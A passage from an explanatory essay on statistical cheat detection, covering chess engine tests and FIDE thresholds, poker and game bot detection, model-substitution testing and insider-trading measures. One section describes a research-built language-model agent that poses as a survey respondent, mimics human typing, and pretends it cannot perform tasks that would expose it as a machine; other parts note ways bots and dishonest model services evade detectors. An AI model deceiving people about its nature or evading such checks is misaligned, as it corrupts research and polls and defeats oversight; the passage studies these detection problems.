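where the error is in scaled pawns. An average error of 0.0689, for example, gives about 2,509. Moves provide a much larger sample than results do: fifty games may contain 1,500 decisions. Even so, the margins are wide for a single event. Paul Morphy's 129 moves in an 1859 match earn him a rating of 2,304, with a 95% range from 1,782 to 2,827.

Players can also achieve high intrinsic ratings without cheating. In games 10 to 29 of their 1984 world championship match, Karpov and Garry Kasparov together played at an intrinsic rating of 3,002, although their official ratings averaged 2,710. No computer of that time could have helped them. Those games included 17 draws in a row, and Regan acknowledges that his measure may overvalue accuracy and undervalue setting the opponent difficult problems.

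### Borislav Ivanov

In December 2012 Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated 2,227, produced a grandmaster-level result over nine games at the Zadar Open in Croatia. He was searched during the tournament, but no physical evidence of cheating emerged. In *The Crown Game Affair*, Regan (2013) reported that Ivanov matched the engine on nearly 70% of his moves. His intrinsic rating was between 3,089 and 3,258, depending on which games and moves Regan counted. Both figures were higher than any he had calculated for Carlsen.

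Regan put the odds against such a performance at around a million to one. To allow for the look-elsewhere effect, he considered how many players' games were being published. An online archive of tournament games covered about 1,000 players a week, so a performance that unlikely would appear there by chance about once every 20 years.

The test measures more than success, as another surprising result helps show. The Scottish master Alan Tate also far exceeded his rating at a tournament in Croatia in 2010, but he matched the engine on only 51% of his moves, and the opponents he beat matched it more often than he did in those games. Ivanov, by contrast, won with moves of extraordinary quality.

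The organisers at Zadar had also switched off the public broadcast of Ivanov's moves for part of the tournament, amid suspicion that someone outside was helping him. When Regan excluded the games without a broadcast, the deviation became much larger. An accomplice who needed the broadcast to follow the games would explain this, but one or two games are too few to prove it. Later in 2013, Ivanov refused to take off his shoes for an inspection at a tournament in Bulgaria, and the organisers disqualified him. Nobody publicly established how he might have received moves.

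### When may statistics stand alone?

Regan had previously given his results weight only when there was other evidence against a player. After the Ivanov case, he asked the Association of Chess Professionals when statistics could count as primary evidence. Later that year he said that a z-score could help arbiters decide whom to watch, support other evidence such as a suspicious visit to the toilet, or serve as evidence on its own. He thought the last use required a score above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5.

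FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, turn these uses into rules. They list only Regan's method as approved. The method combines three tests into one z-score: how often the player chose the engine's first move, how often the player chose a move equal in value to the best, and the average scaled error.

| Situation | Z-score in FIDE's rules | Frequency among honest players |
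|---|---|---|
| Over the board, no other evidence | 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million |
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | 1 in almost 100,000 |
| Other evidence exists | 2.50, in support | 1 in about 161 |

A score above the relevant threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. Ivanov's million-to-one result corresponds to a z-score of about 4.75, which would be close to the threshold today. He might well exceed it, because Regan had two partly independent tests in 2013 and had not yet worked out how to combine them. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests solely on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing above their rating.

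The threshold is lower online because cheating is more common there. FIDE estimates that the odds against fair play are about 1,000 to 1 for an online score of 4.25. But this estimate leaves out the test's power, which is the share of cheats who reach the threshold. If only one in ten does, the odds fall to about 100 to 1. Regan has argued that low power does not weaken the case against a player, because an insensitive test would also give honest players fewer high scores. That doesn't seem right for his own test, because he calibrates it to the bell curve, which fixes how often honest players exceed a threshold, however many cheats do.

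Full analysis takes hours of computing per game, so arbiters start with a quick screening test. It scores each performance like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, where 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. It uses broad averages instead of a separate probability for each move, and Regan says it should never decide a case. High screening scores often disappear in the full test because the player had faced unusually forcing positions. In 2023, one player rated in the 1,400s reached 75, five standard deviations above normal, while scoring only 4 points out of 9.

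### Hans Niemann

In September 2022 the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis, and Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating over the board. Carlsen later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no sign of cheating. In October 2022 Chess.com published a report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, most recently in 2020. The two findings covered different games, though many people took them as a contradiction. Chess.com said it had no direct evidence of cheating in the game against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Chess.com also had information that Regan's model does not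 use, such as when a player switched to another window on the computer.

Niemann's rapid rise in rating, from 2,465 to 2,700, also raised suspicion, and commentators argued about whether an honest player could improve so quickly. Regan notes that the dispute exposed a lack of comprehensive studies of how young players' ratings normally develop. Without such studies, nobody had a good baseline for judging how unusual his rise was.

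Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com, and they settled in 2023. Regan's finding is good evidence that Niemann was not regularly using an engine in the in-person games, but much weaker evidence that he never received a single move from one.

### One or two good moves

A strong player may not need an engine for most of a game and may gain more from knowing the best move at one critical moment. Such selective cheating is the main limit on any test that looks for too many good moves.

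In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the benefit of occasional engine help by having Stockfish play against itself with both sides limited to a rating of 1,500. A much stronger version, rated 3,190, could replace one or two of White's moves. It chose when to do so by comparing the estimated gain in White's expected final score with the gain from waiting for a better opportunity. White averaged 0.515 points per game without help, 0.705 with one replacement and 0.822 with two. By the standard rating formula, one replacement was worth about 140 rating points and two were worth about 255.

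Nearly all of the benefit came from timing. When Keren replaced one randomly chosen move, White averaged 0.512, no better than without help. Five random replacements raised the average only to 0.585. A cheat therefore needs an accomplice or device that can identify the right moment to help.

These games were between engines, which convert an advantage into a win more reliably than people do. After comparing them with human games at the same level, Keren lowered the estimate for one move from 0.71 to about 0.63. The benefit is probably even smaller for grandmasters, who make fewer large mistakes that one move could correct.

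By a rough calculation, help on two moves per game would have little effect on a player's count of engine matches. Suppose a grandmaster makes 30 relevant decisions per game and normally matches the engine on 56% of them, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 matches per game. If he receives help on two hard moves that he would each have found only 20% of the time, he gains 1.6 matches on average. Over nine games this raises his z-score by about 1.8, or around 1.5 after the correction for dependence. He would have to cheat this way in 90 to 100 games before the expected increase in his z-score reached 5. He might be caught sooner with Regan's measure of average error, but an investigator with only one tournament's games would probably see nothing unusual.

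### Does accuracy rise when the position gets hard?

Selective cheating might still show in the pattern of good moves. Honest players generally make more mistakes in hard positions, so it is suspicious when a player becomes more accurate in them, even if their overall accuracy is ordinary. Turk and Polson (2026) try to detect this pattern in *Chess Signatures of Play* by tracking position difficulty and move quality through each game.

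They plot the two quantities against each other and draw a line from one turn to the next. If good moves tend to come just after hard positions, the line traces loops in a consistent direction. They measure these loops with

A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁),

where c is the difficulty at each turn and q is the quality of the move. Suppose the difficulty over three turns is 0, 1, 0. An honest player who errs on the hard turn might have qualities of 0, −1, 0, which gives A = 0. If an unusually good move comes on the following turn, the qualities are 0, 0, 1 and A = ½. Turk and Polson combine this measure with five similar ones, compare each game with the player's honest games, and accumulate the evidence in an e-process.

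In simulations, a cheat can rearrange good and bad moves without changing the average error or the number of moves that match the engine's. A simplified version of Regan's z-score, based on the number of matches, then cannot distinguish the cheat from an honest player. The path test flagged 61% of such cheats within 40 games, but it did badly against players who received a little help on every move. An ordinary count of matches caught those players easily. A test that combined both kinds of evidence worked well against both kinds of cheat.

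The path test still worked only when a player cheated a lot. The table shows how often it flagged a simulated player who made 40 moves in each of 40 games.

| Assisted moves per game | Chance of a flag within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Help on fewer than about a fifth of the moves therefore mostly goes undetected. Keren's engine gained most of its advantage from one or two moves per game, far below that level.

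Another problem with the formula is that the simulated cheat plays the unusually good move one turn *after* the hard position, but a real cheat would want help on the hard move itself. In the three-turn example, help on the hard move would give qualities of 0, 1, 0, and A would again be zero, as it is for the honest player. An investigator could look for such help more directly by comparing a player's number of matches with Regan's expected number, separately for hard and easy positions.

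All of these power figures come from simulated games that used random numbers for difficulty and move quality. Turk and Polson say the next step is to use public game databases and a fixed engine, and to add assisted games whose labels come from an independent source. Researchers could produce these by giving volunteers engine moves at recorded moments. They would also need a few hundred honest games by each player, played at the same time control and when the player was about as strong as in the games being tested. Otherwise the test could mistake improvement or a new opening for cheating. Researchers would also have to use real games to estimate how the evidence from one game relates to the next, instead of assuming independence, because players get tired or gain confidence during a tournament.

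## How are bots told apart from people?

Quality of play is a poorer guide to cheating in online poker than in chess, where a cheat plays moves that are too good for their rating. A poker bot is a program that takes a person's seat and plays for money, and most early ones played badly. *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (Dance, 2011) quotes Darse Billings, who had run data analytics at the site Full Tilt, as saying that more than 90% of bots were losing money. A site that looked only for suspicious winners would have missed nearly all of them.

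Poker bots have become much stronger. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player poker. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) describes a Siberian group whose software made significant profits from human opponents. Investigators can't tell a good bot from a good human player by winnings alone, so they have to study how an account plays.

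### Measuring a poker player

Decision times are an obvious place to start. In poker, people fold a worthless hand in a second and may think for twenty before calling a large bet. A crude bot waits for a fixed time, or for a random time unrelated to the difficulty of the decision. The average time is of little use, because anyone can program a bot to wait five seconds. The full distribution of times and the link between time and difficulty are more useful. The distribution of bet sizes can also help. A bot that always bets two-thirds of the pot produces one sharp peak at that fraction, while people who type amounts tend to choose round numbers. However, most poker software has buttons for common fractions of the pot, so people produce peaks too.

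Bots can also play for longer and at more tables than people can. TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots* describes a player who noticed three accounts with nearly the same strategy and found that no other accounts on the site played longer hours. But volume alone is a weak test. In *Improving PokerStars's Bot Detection Techniques* (2009), a former bot developer recalls playing 10 to 15 two-player tournaments on a typical day, while his bot played 40 to 50. He guessed that this put the bot in the top 1% by volume, yet PokerStars took many months to suspend it. He added that a bot's owner can spread the games over several accounts.

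A person's strategy changes with fatigue and mood. Poker players speak of tilt, the reckless play that often follows the loss of a big pot. Suppose an account voluntarily enters 24% of pots, and an investigator splits 50,000 of its hands into 50 blocks of 1,000. If the account is a bot with a fixed strategy, the share will still vary between blocks because the cards vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76/1,000), or 1.35 percentage points. If it is a person whose moods shift the underlying rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard deviation rises to 2.4 points. The person's variance is then about three times the bot's, a difference that 50 blocks would show clearly. However, a very disciplined professional might look like the bot, and a programmer could make a bot's strategy vary as a person's does.

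A subtler measure is how closely a player follows an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Programs called solvers compute approximations to it. Suppose a player bets the size of the pot in the last round. The opponent must risk one pot to win two, so a call breaks even if the bettor is bluffing one time in three. In the textbook case, the equilibrium strategy is therefore to bluff with exactly a third of these bets. People find it hard to keep to such a frequency. But an investigator would need about 400 such bets to separate a bluffing rate of 33% from one of 40% by three standard deviations. Outsiders rarely have that many, because they don't see the bettor's cards when a bluff succeeds. The site has access to every card and can run the test, but it still has to allow for professionals who memorise what solvers recommend.

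### Twin accounts

Similarity between two accounts' play can be much stronger evidence than either account's winnings. Suppose an account wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 100,000 hands. A typical standard deviation for no-limit poker is about 90 big blinds per 100 hands, so the standard error of the average is 90/√1,000, or 2.8. The z-score is less than 1.8, and a player who only breaks even would do at least this well about one time in 25.

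The share of pots the account enters is far more precise. Over the same 100,000 hands, the measured rate for a true rate of 24% has a standard error of 0.135 percentage points, so two copies of one program would finish within 0.4 points of each other about 96% of the time. If regular players' rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, two unrelated players would come that close only about 5.6% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 17. Six independent, equally informative statistics would multiply to a ratio of about 25 million.

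The look-elsewhere effect still applies, because 1,000 regular players form 499,500 pairs. If the six statistics were independent, the chance of finding even one innocent pair that matched on all of them would be only about 1 in 60. But poker statistics are correlated, since someone who enters many pots also tends to raise with more hands. If the six carried only as much information as three independent ones, about 90 innocent pairs would match.

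An investigator can avoid guessing at these correlations by measuring how similar real players are. PokerTableRatings, a site that collected players' results, did this in July 2010 after a player posted his suspicions about three PokerStars accounts. *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* (2010) describes its analysis. PokerTableRatings found ten accounts that were very similar on 28 statistics. It then chose six statistics and calculated the distance between one of the suspected bots and every player who had played at least 100,000 hands that year at the same stakes:

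d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₆ − y₆)²],

where the x's are one account's statistics and the y's are the other's. None of the suspected bots was more than 2.39 away. The nearest other player was 32.94 away.

Chance alone would put two copies of the same program about 2.4 apart if each statistic were a percentage near 50% based on 5,000 decisions. The ten accounts were therefore about as close as one would expect if they shared a strategy.

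Ten accounts could share a strategy without being automated, because ten people could follow the same detailed instructions or one person could own all the accounts. But PokerTableRatings had other evidence. The accounts had moved down in stakes at about the same times, from $1/$2 games to $0.50/$1 and then $0.25/$0.50, even though they were winning. They also shared an odd habit. In one common situation they either bet everything or made a smaller bluff, and if anyone called or raised the smaller bet, they always gave up when faced with another bet.

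PokerStars said it had reached the same conclusion in its own investigation. It had delayed closing the accounts while it looked for related ones, to avoid alerting their owners. Dance reports that the company returned more than $57,000 to players and hired Bryan Taylor, the professional who had tipped it off.

Players are still finding bots before sites act on them. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) reports that a user of the poker forum Two Plus Two identified more than 130 suspected bots on WPT Global over four months, and that the site eventually banned many of them. *Hiding Behind Cards* (Altman and Nonnecke, 2013) notes that checking accounts by hand is weak because it depends on the administrators' ability to tell bots from normal players.

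### How many bots were on QQPK?

A much larger case arose in October 2026 at QQPK, a new poker site aimed mostly at Asian players. Mullan (2026), in *QQPK Poker Bot Claims*, reports that an anonymous analyst examined 24 million player-hands (one player's part in one hand) from three months of tournaments. The analyst attributed about 17.5 million, or 73%, to roughly 12,000 bot accounts and published 11,469 of the account names. An earlier investigation by players had flagged 2,587 accounts. QQPK confirmed part of the problem, permanently banned 724 accounts for automated play and other serious violations, and promised $300,000 in compensation.

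The analyst ran the same filters on a similar amount of PokerStars data and found no matches. Even with much looser filters, only three players matched, and they looked like ordinary amateurs. This is a valuable check, but PokerStars players may not be a good baseline for QQPK players. The filters would also find nothing on PokerStars if they were picking up something peculiar to QQPK's software, tournaments or clientele rather than bots.

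The accounts also had short records. The analyst's figures imply an average of about 1,460 hands each, so the standard error on the share of pots entered would be more than 1 percentage point, compared with 0.135 in the example above. That makes a match between two accounts much weaker evidence. To identify bots from so few hands, the analyst would have needed either accounts with habits rigid enough to show up quickly or evidence from whole groups of accounts. Hundreds of the flagged accounts had names built on identical templates, which is evidence about the group but doesn't show that each account was a bot.

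QQPK could use its own records of log-ins, devices and payments to narrow the gap between 724 and 12,000. Outsiders depend on software that records hands during play. GGPoker, another large site, banned such software in the same month for security reasons, so fewer people will be able to make this kind of check there.

### Keystrokes and network packets

Researchers built some of the first automatic bot tests for online role-playing games, where players kill monsters and collect treasure for hours. Bots are well suited to this work, and their owners can sell the treasure for real money.

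*Battle of Botcraft* (Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues, 2009) compared 55 hours of mouse and keyboard input from 30 people playing *World of Warcraft* with 40 hours from Glider, a popular bot run in ten configurations. The bot's movements were faster, straighter and more regular than the players'.

| Measure | Bot | People |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses less than 0.1 seconds apart | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| Keys held for less than 0.12 seconds | 36.9% | 3.9% |
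| Mouse movements in a perfectly straight line | 81.7% | 14.1% |
| Drag-and-drop movements finished within 0.3 seconds | 100% | 56.6% |

Gianvecchio and colleagues trained a small neural network to score four actions at a time. The system decided by majority vote over nine scores, which took about 40 seconds of play to collect. In tests on people and bot configurations that were not in the training data, it identified 99.8% of the bot's play and never classified a person as a bot. Without retraining, but with an adjusted threshold, it also identified 86.4% of the play of a different bot in another game, *Diablo 2*, again with no false positives. This is good evidence that the network had learned patterns that were not specific to Glider.

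The system's perfect score on people is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because Gianvecchio and colleagues tried many settings and chose one that had produced no false positives. When they used eleven scores instead of nine, the false positive rate was 0.1% per decision. The system makes about 270 decisions in three hours of play, so an honest player would have a 24% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent. The study also included only 30 people, so a system that misjudges almost one person in ten could have made no errors.

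In *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues tried to detect bots in *Ragnarok Online* without seeing the keyboard or mouse, using the timing of messages between the player's computer and the game server. An internal timer triggered one bot's messages, so they tended to be separated by multiples of a sixteenth of a second. Bots also often responded to updates from the server within a few thousandths of a second. Unlike people, they generally didn't slow down when the network was slow.

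Their two best tests measured how regular response times were and how regularly activity rose and fell over longer periods. When the system flagged a player only if both tests indicated a bot, it made no false accusations and was right 90% of the time, given 10,000 messages. When either test was enough, it missed fewer than 1% of bot segments and was right 95% of the time, given only 2,000 messages. But the human data came from four people who had played for about 20 hours in total, compared with 186 hours from the two bot programs.

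Chen and colleagues also tested ways to evade their system. Short random delays hid the regular response times but not the longer pattern. Mostly short delays with an occasional very long one hid both, but the bot then took about four times as long to do the same work. A test can therefore limit the damage even when bots evade it, if acting like a person makes them less productive. This protection is much weaker in poker, where a bot has to wait for the other players anyway.

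### Agents that write and click like people

In Chen and colleagues' time, a game administrator could expose a bot by talking to it, but that no longer works because of language models. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers and adjusts its writing to the person's education. It also varies its reading times, moves the mouse in a lifelike way and types its answers one key at a time, with typos and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

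Some of Westwood's questions were easy for a language model but too hard for nearly any person, such as a request to reproduce a long legal text word for word. Succeeding would reveal a machine, but the agent usually pretended that it couldn't do the task. Westwood also calculated that just 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

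Timing can still help when nobody has tried to disguise it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, people may pose as machines. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a regular schedule. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used this schedule to look for human involvement, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would score 0, and one that posts at random moments would score about 1. People who prompt an agent in bursts, with long breaks between them, would push the score higher.

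Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. About 15% of active accounts fell into the first group and 55% into the second. The second figure is harder to interpret, because an agent that replies whenever someone mentions it may have a very irregular record without any human help if the people or agents it replies to post irregularly. A person could also produce a regular record by writing posts by hand and having a program publish them on schedule.

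Agents that operate web browsers often leave cruder traces. Many send a click straight to a button without moving the cursor across the page, then pause several seconds while the model generates the next action. Gianvecchio and colleagues' system might well detect this. But these traces come from the software that connects the model to the browser, which a developer can change without changing the model.

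Comparisons across accounts seem more likely to keep working than checks on single accounts. If one person uses the same model to produce 500 survey respondents, each may be believable alone, but together they may agree too often or make the same rare mistakes. The person can give each respondent a different character, but then has to make the variety realistic across the whole group, including the links between age, income, opinions and writing style. To check this, investigators would need a large sample of answers from people verified in some other way. Such samples are becoming harder to collect online because bots are hard to tell apart from people.

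### Honest people who look automated

All of these tests can flag people who work in unusual ways. Professional poker players keep long hours, play many tables at once, use keyboard shortcuts and learn the same strategies from the same solvers. They would look mechanical compared with a null model of casual players. Gianvecchio and colleagues studied few people like this, since most of their 30 volunteers were students who played new characters in a laboratory.

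The problem is more serious for disabled users, whose mouse paths and typing rhythm may resemble a browsing agent's more than other people's. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, so they may produce no mouse movements at all. Someone who uses voice control can click on the exact centre of a button without moving the cursor there. Dictation software can insert a whole paragraph at once, which looks like pasted text. A test's published false positive rate doesn't apply to these users if the researchers who built the test recruited none of them.

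Tools for detecting bots on social media can misclassify many real people. Botometer, a widely used tool, scored Twitter accounts on how automated they seemed. *The Rise and Fall of 'Social Bot' Research* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2021) reports a test of Botometer on accounts whose owners were known. In 2018, at the threshold many researchers used, it classed nearly half of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. Some of these accounts were partly automated, because politicians' staff often write posts and schedule them in advance, but none were the fake people that researchers were using Botometer to count.

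The check is a good one because the group contained practically no fake accounts, so almost every flag was a false positive. A site could run the same check on groups that its tests are likely to misjudge, such as verified professionals, screen-reader users and people who dictate. It could then set a separate threshold for each group, or drop the measurements that don't work for them. For example, a lack of mouse movements is not evidence that a screen-reader user is a bot. As another safeguard, Chen and colleagues suggested using passive tests only to choose suspects, then giving those few a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. However, AI systems now solve many of these puzzles, and some are difficult for disabled people.

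### Which model is answering?

Sometimes people know that a machine is answering but not which one. Companies sell access to language models over the internet, and a customer who pays for one model could receive a cheaper version. The company might, for example, store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A single answer rarely shows which version the customer received, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

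Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) treat this as a comparison of two samples in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The null model is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. As with the poker accounts, the test looks for differences larger than chance would produce, but here a close match is what an honest service would produce.

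They measure the difference with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a rule for how similar two answers are, and a simple one is to count the positions at which they have the same piece of text. The squared discrepancy is then

D² = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the service's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

Suppose the prompt asks for a coin toss. The trusted model answers "heads" 70% of the time, and the service answers "heads" 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and an answer from the trusted model agrees with one from the service with probability 0.5 too. D² is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

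D² is never exactly zero in real samples, so the customer needs to know how large it could be by chance. To find out, the customer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, recalculate D², and repeat this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. This method doesn't require any theory of how language models choose their words.

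The test had a median power of 77.4% against the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, with an average of only ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. A software error or a different default setting would also change the answers, and the test cannot identify the cause, so the results do not show that eleven companies were cheating.

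A dishonest company could make the test much less effective by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time. If it did so for one request in five in the coin example, the service would answer "heads" 66% of the time, D² would fall from 0.08 to 0.0032, and the customer would need about 25 times as many answers to detect the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines this tactic and finds that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. A company that recognised the test prompts could also send only those to the genuine model.

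If the service reveals the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, the customer can compare those directly instead of estimating them from hundreds of answers, but many services don't reveal them. Either way, the customer needs a trusted copy of the model, which is possible for Llama because Meta publishes it. If the developer keeps the model private, an outsider can only compare today's answers with earlier ones from the same service. That can show that the model has changed, but not whether the earlier version was the one the company had advertised.

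## How do securities regulators recognise trading on inside information?

Regulators can recognise trading on inside information, if at all, by how the trades relate to news that comes out later. The tests that expose bots are of little use here, because a person who trades on a tip may place ordinary orders at an ordinary pace. Regulators can start from an announcement and check whether prices or trading volumes moved before it, or start from a trader and check whether one account keeps buying shortly before unrelated announcements.

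### An event study by hand

The standard tool for the first approach is an event study, which compares a share's return before an announcement with the return normally expected. Suppose a company announces on a Thursday morning that it has agreed to a takeover. An investigator looks at an earlier period, which news of the deal is unlikely to have affected, and finds that the share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market. The returns below are invented.

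| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +2.9% | +2.3% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | +3.4% | +4.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 6.3%. If daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the standard deviation over two independent days is 1.5% × √2, or 2.1%, and the z-score is about 3.0. If returns followed a bell curve, the probability of a rise at least that large would be about 1 in 670. This probability overstates the evidence, because big moves in share prices are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

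The z-score also depends on the length of the window. If the investigator had found the same 6.3% over ten days, it would have been only 1.3. A longer window includes people who bought earlier, but it also adds noise that makes their trading harder to detect.

### How clean is the London market?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, uses event studies to calculate the share of takeover announcements each year that followed an abnormal rise in the target's price. *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version. It measures the abnormal return over the 48 hours before the announcement, using prices at five-minute intervals, and ranks it against the returns over other 48-hour stretches from an earlier 60-day period. Ranking avoids the need to assume that returns follow a bell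 curve.

The FCA then does the same for 500 randomly chosen shares over the same 48 hours, and flags the takeover only if it ranks in the top tenth of the whole group. This second step matters when the whole market is volatile. In a trial on 2022 data, it removed five takeovers whose price rises had looked abnormal against their own history but not against other shares, and added six that the old method had missed.

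The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* puts the figure for 2025 at 41.1%, against a five-year average of 33.74%. It does not follow that insiders traded before 41% of takeovers. A test that flags the top tenth will flag about 10% of announcements even if nobody knows anything. If x is the share with a real early rise, and the test catches all of them, then

x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.411,

which gives an x of about 35%.

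Some of those rises have a public cause. City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press* reports that the media had written about 42 of 110 deals involving London-listed companies before any official statement. People who buy shares after reading about a deal in the press are not insider dealing. But somebody may have leaked the story, and others may have traded on the leak before it was printed, so press coverage doesn't rule out insider dealing.

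MoneyAM reports that the FCA also blamed volatile markets for the rise in its 2025 figures. That explanation is less convincing for the takeover statistic, since the FCA redesigned it to remove market-wide volatility. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with somewhere between 65 and 100 usable takeovers a year, the statistic has a standard error of five or six percentage points. The increase from 38% in 2024 is therefore little evidence of a real change. Figures from before the 2024 redesign are not comparable, because the new method also counts price rises on announcement day.

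Another FCA measure focuses more on the trader than on the event. It identifies trading by participants who do not usually trade a particular share, traded it much more heavily than usual in the direction of the coming news, and made a significant profit. The FCA's results table, *OE-M08*, shows that 5.5% of trading in the sensitive periods before price-moving news looked anomalous in 2025. Only about 0.5% of all trading took place in those periods.

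### Option trading before takeovers

The takeover statistic covers only shares. A person who knows about a bid can make far more with options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share trades at $50 and a call with a fixed price of $55 costs 50 cents. The call is "out of the money" because using it today would lose money. If a bidder then offers $65.50, the share gains 31% and the call is worth $10.50, or 21 times its cost.

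In *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017) looked for such purchases before 1,859 American takeovers between 1996 and 2012. They predicted each target's daily option volume from the volume of the whole options market, market volatility and share returns, then added up the excess above this prediction during the 30 days before the announcement. In 467 cases, or 25%, call volume was abnormally high at the 5% significance level. The excess was greatest in out-of-the-money calls.

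They then checked each deal for innocent explanations. News or rumours had appeared before 40 of the 467 announcements, and activist investors had disclosed large stakes before 17. In 181 cases share trading volume was also abnormal, so option traders might have been reacting to the stock market. Registered company insiders had reported no option trades. After these and similar checks, the researchers could find no public explanation for the option trading before 236 of the takeovers.

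The count of 236 suspicious deals is probably too high. A test at the 5% level should flag 5% of ordinary companies, but when Augustin and colleagues applied theirs to similar companies that were not takeover targets, it flagged 13% to 14%. At that rate, as many as half of the 467 flags could be false positives. But abnormal call volume averaged 11,145 contracts for the takeover targets and 1,011 for the most closely matched companies, so some people were evidently anticipating bids. Augustin acknowledged in IR Impact's *Shining a light on insider trading during M&A* (2014) that some of them may have been making educated guesses.

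### The probability of informed trading

Economists have also tried to detect informed traders without waiting for an announcement. *Liquidity, Information, and Infrequently Traded Stocks* (Easley et al., 1996) introduced the best-known method, the probability of informed trading (PIN), which uses only the daily numbers of buy and sell orders.

In the model, private news arrives on a given day with probability α, and it is bad news with probability δ. Uninformed traders send an average of ε buy orders and ε sell orders a day, whatever the news. Informed traders trade only on days with news, when they send an average of μ orders, all in the same direction.

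| Kind of day | Probability | Buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private news | 1 − α | ε | ε |
| Good news | α(1 − δ) | ε + μ | ε |
| Bad news | αδ | ε | ε + μ |

The average number of informed orders per day is therefore αμ, and PIN is their share of all orders:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε).

If news arrives on a quarter of days, informed traders place 60 orders on each of those days, and uninformed traders place 50 buy and 50 sell orders every day, PIN is 15/115, or 13%. Researchers can't observe these rates directly, so they take several months of order counts and find the rates that make those counts most probable, assuming that orders arrive independently at random.

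PIN depends heavily on that assumption. Under the model, 110 buy orders and 50 sell orders are about 400 billion times more probable on a day with good news than on a day without any. But uninformed people often buy together, perhaps because a columnist recommended the share or a fund had cash to invest, and the model treats such buying as a sign of private information. PIN also describes a share over a period, so even a perfect estimate would not identify which orders were informed.

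### Testing the measures on known insiders

PIN and similar measures are hard to check because informed traders do not usually identify themselves. But American law requires investors who acquire more than 5% of a company's shares to disclose it on a form called Schedule 13D, which lists their recent purchases. While buying, these investors knew their own plans, which were valuable private information that they could generally use legally. Collin-Dufresne and Fos, in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, found that when these investors traded aggressively, PIN and two other common measures wrongly suggested that other traders faced little danger from informed ones.

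Kenneth Ahern ran a similar test with illegal trades, which he collected by hand. The measures he tested included:

- **Absolute order imbalance:** the gap between buying and selling as a share of all trading, whichever side is larger. For 110 buys and 50 sells it is 60/160, or 0.375.
- **Effective spread:** twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the quoted buying and selling prices.
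- **Kyle's lambda:** how far the price moves for a given amount of net buying.
- **Amihud illiquidity:** the size of a price move relative to the money traded.

Ahern (2020), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, found that only the first two measures reliably predicted illegal trading, and only when the information was short-lived. When insiders had longer to act, none of the standard measures he considered was reliable. Someone who learns of tomorrow's announcement has to buy today, even if that moves the price, while someone who learns of a merger two months ahead can wait for busy days, when extra orders barely move it. The measures are therefore unreliable for detecting the traders who have the most time to build a large position.

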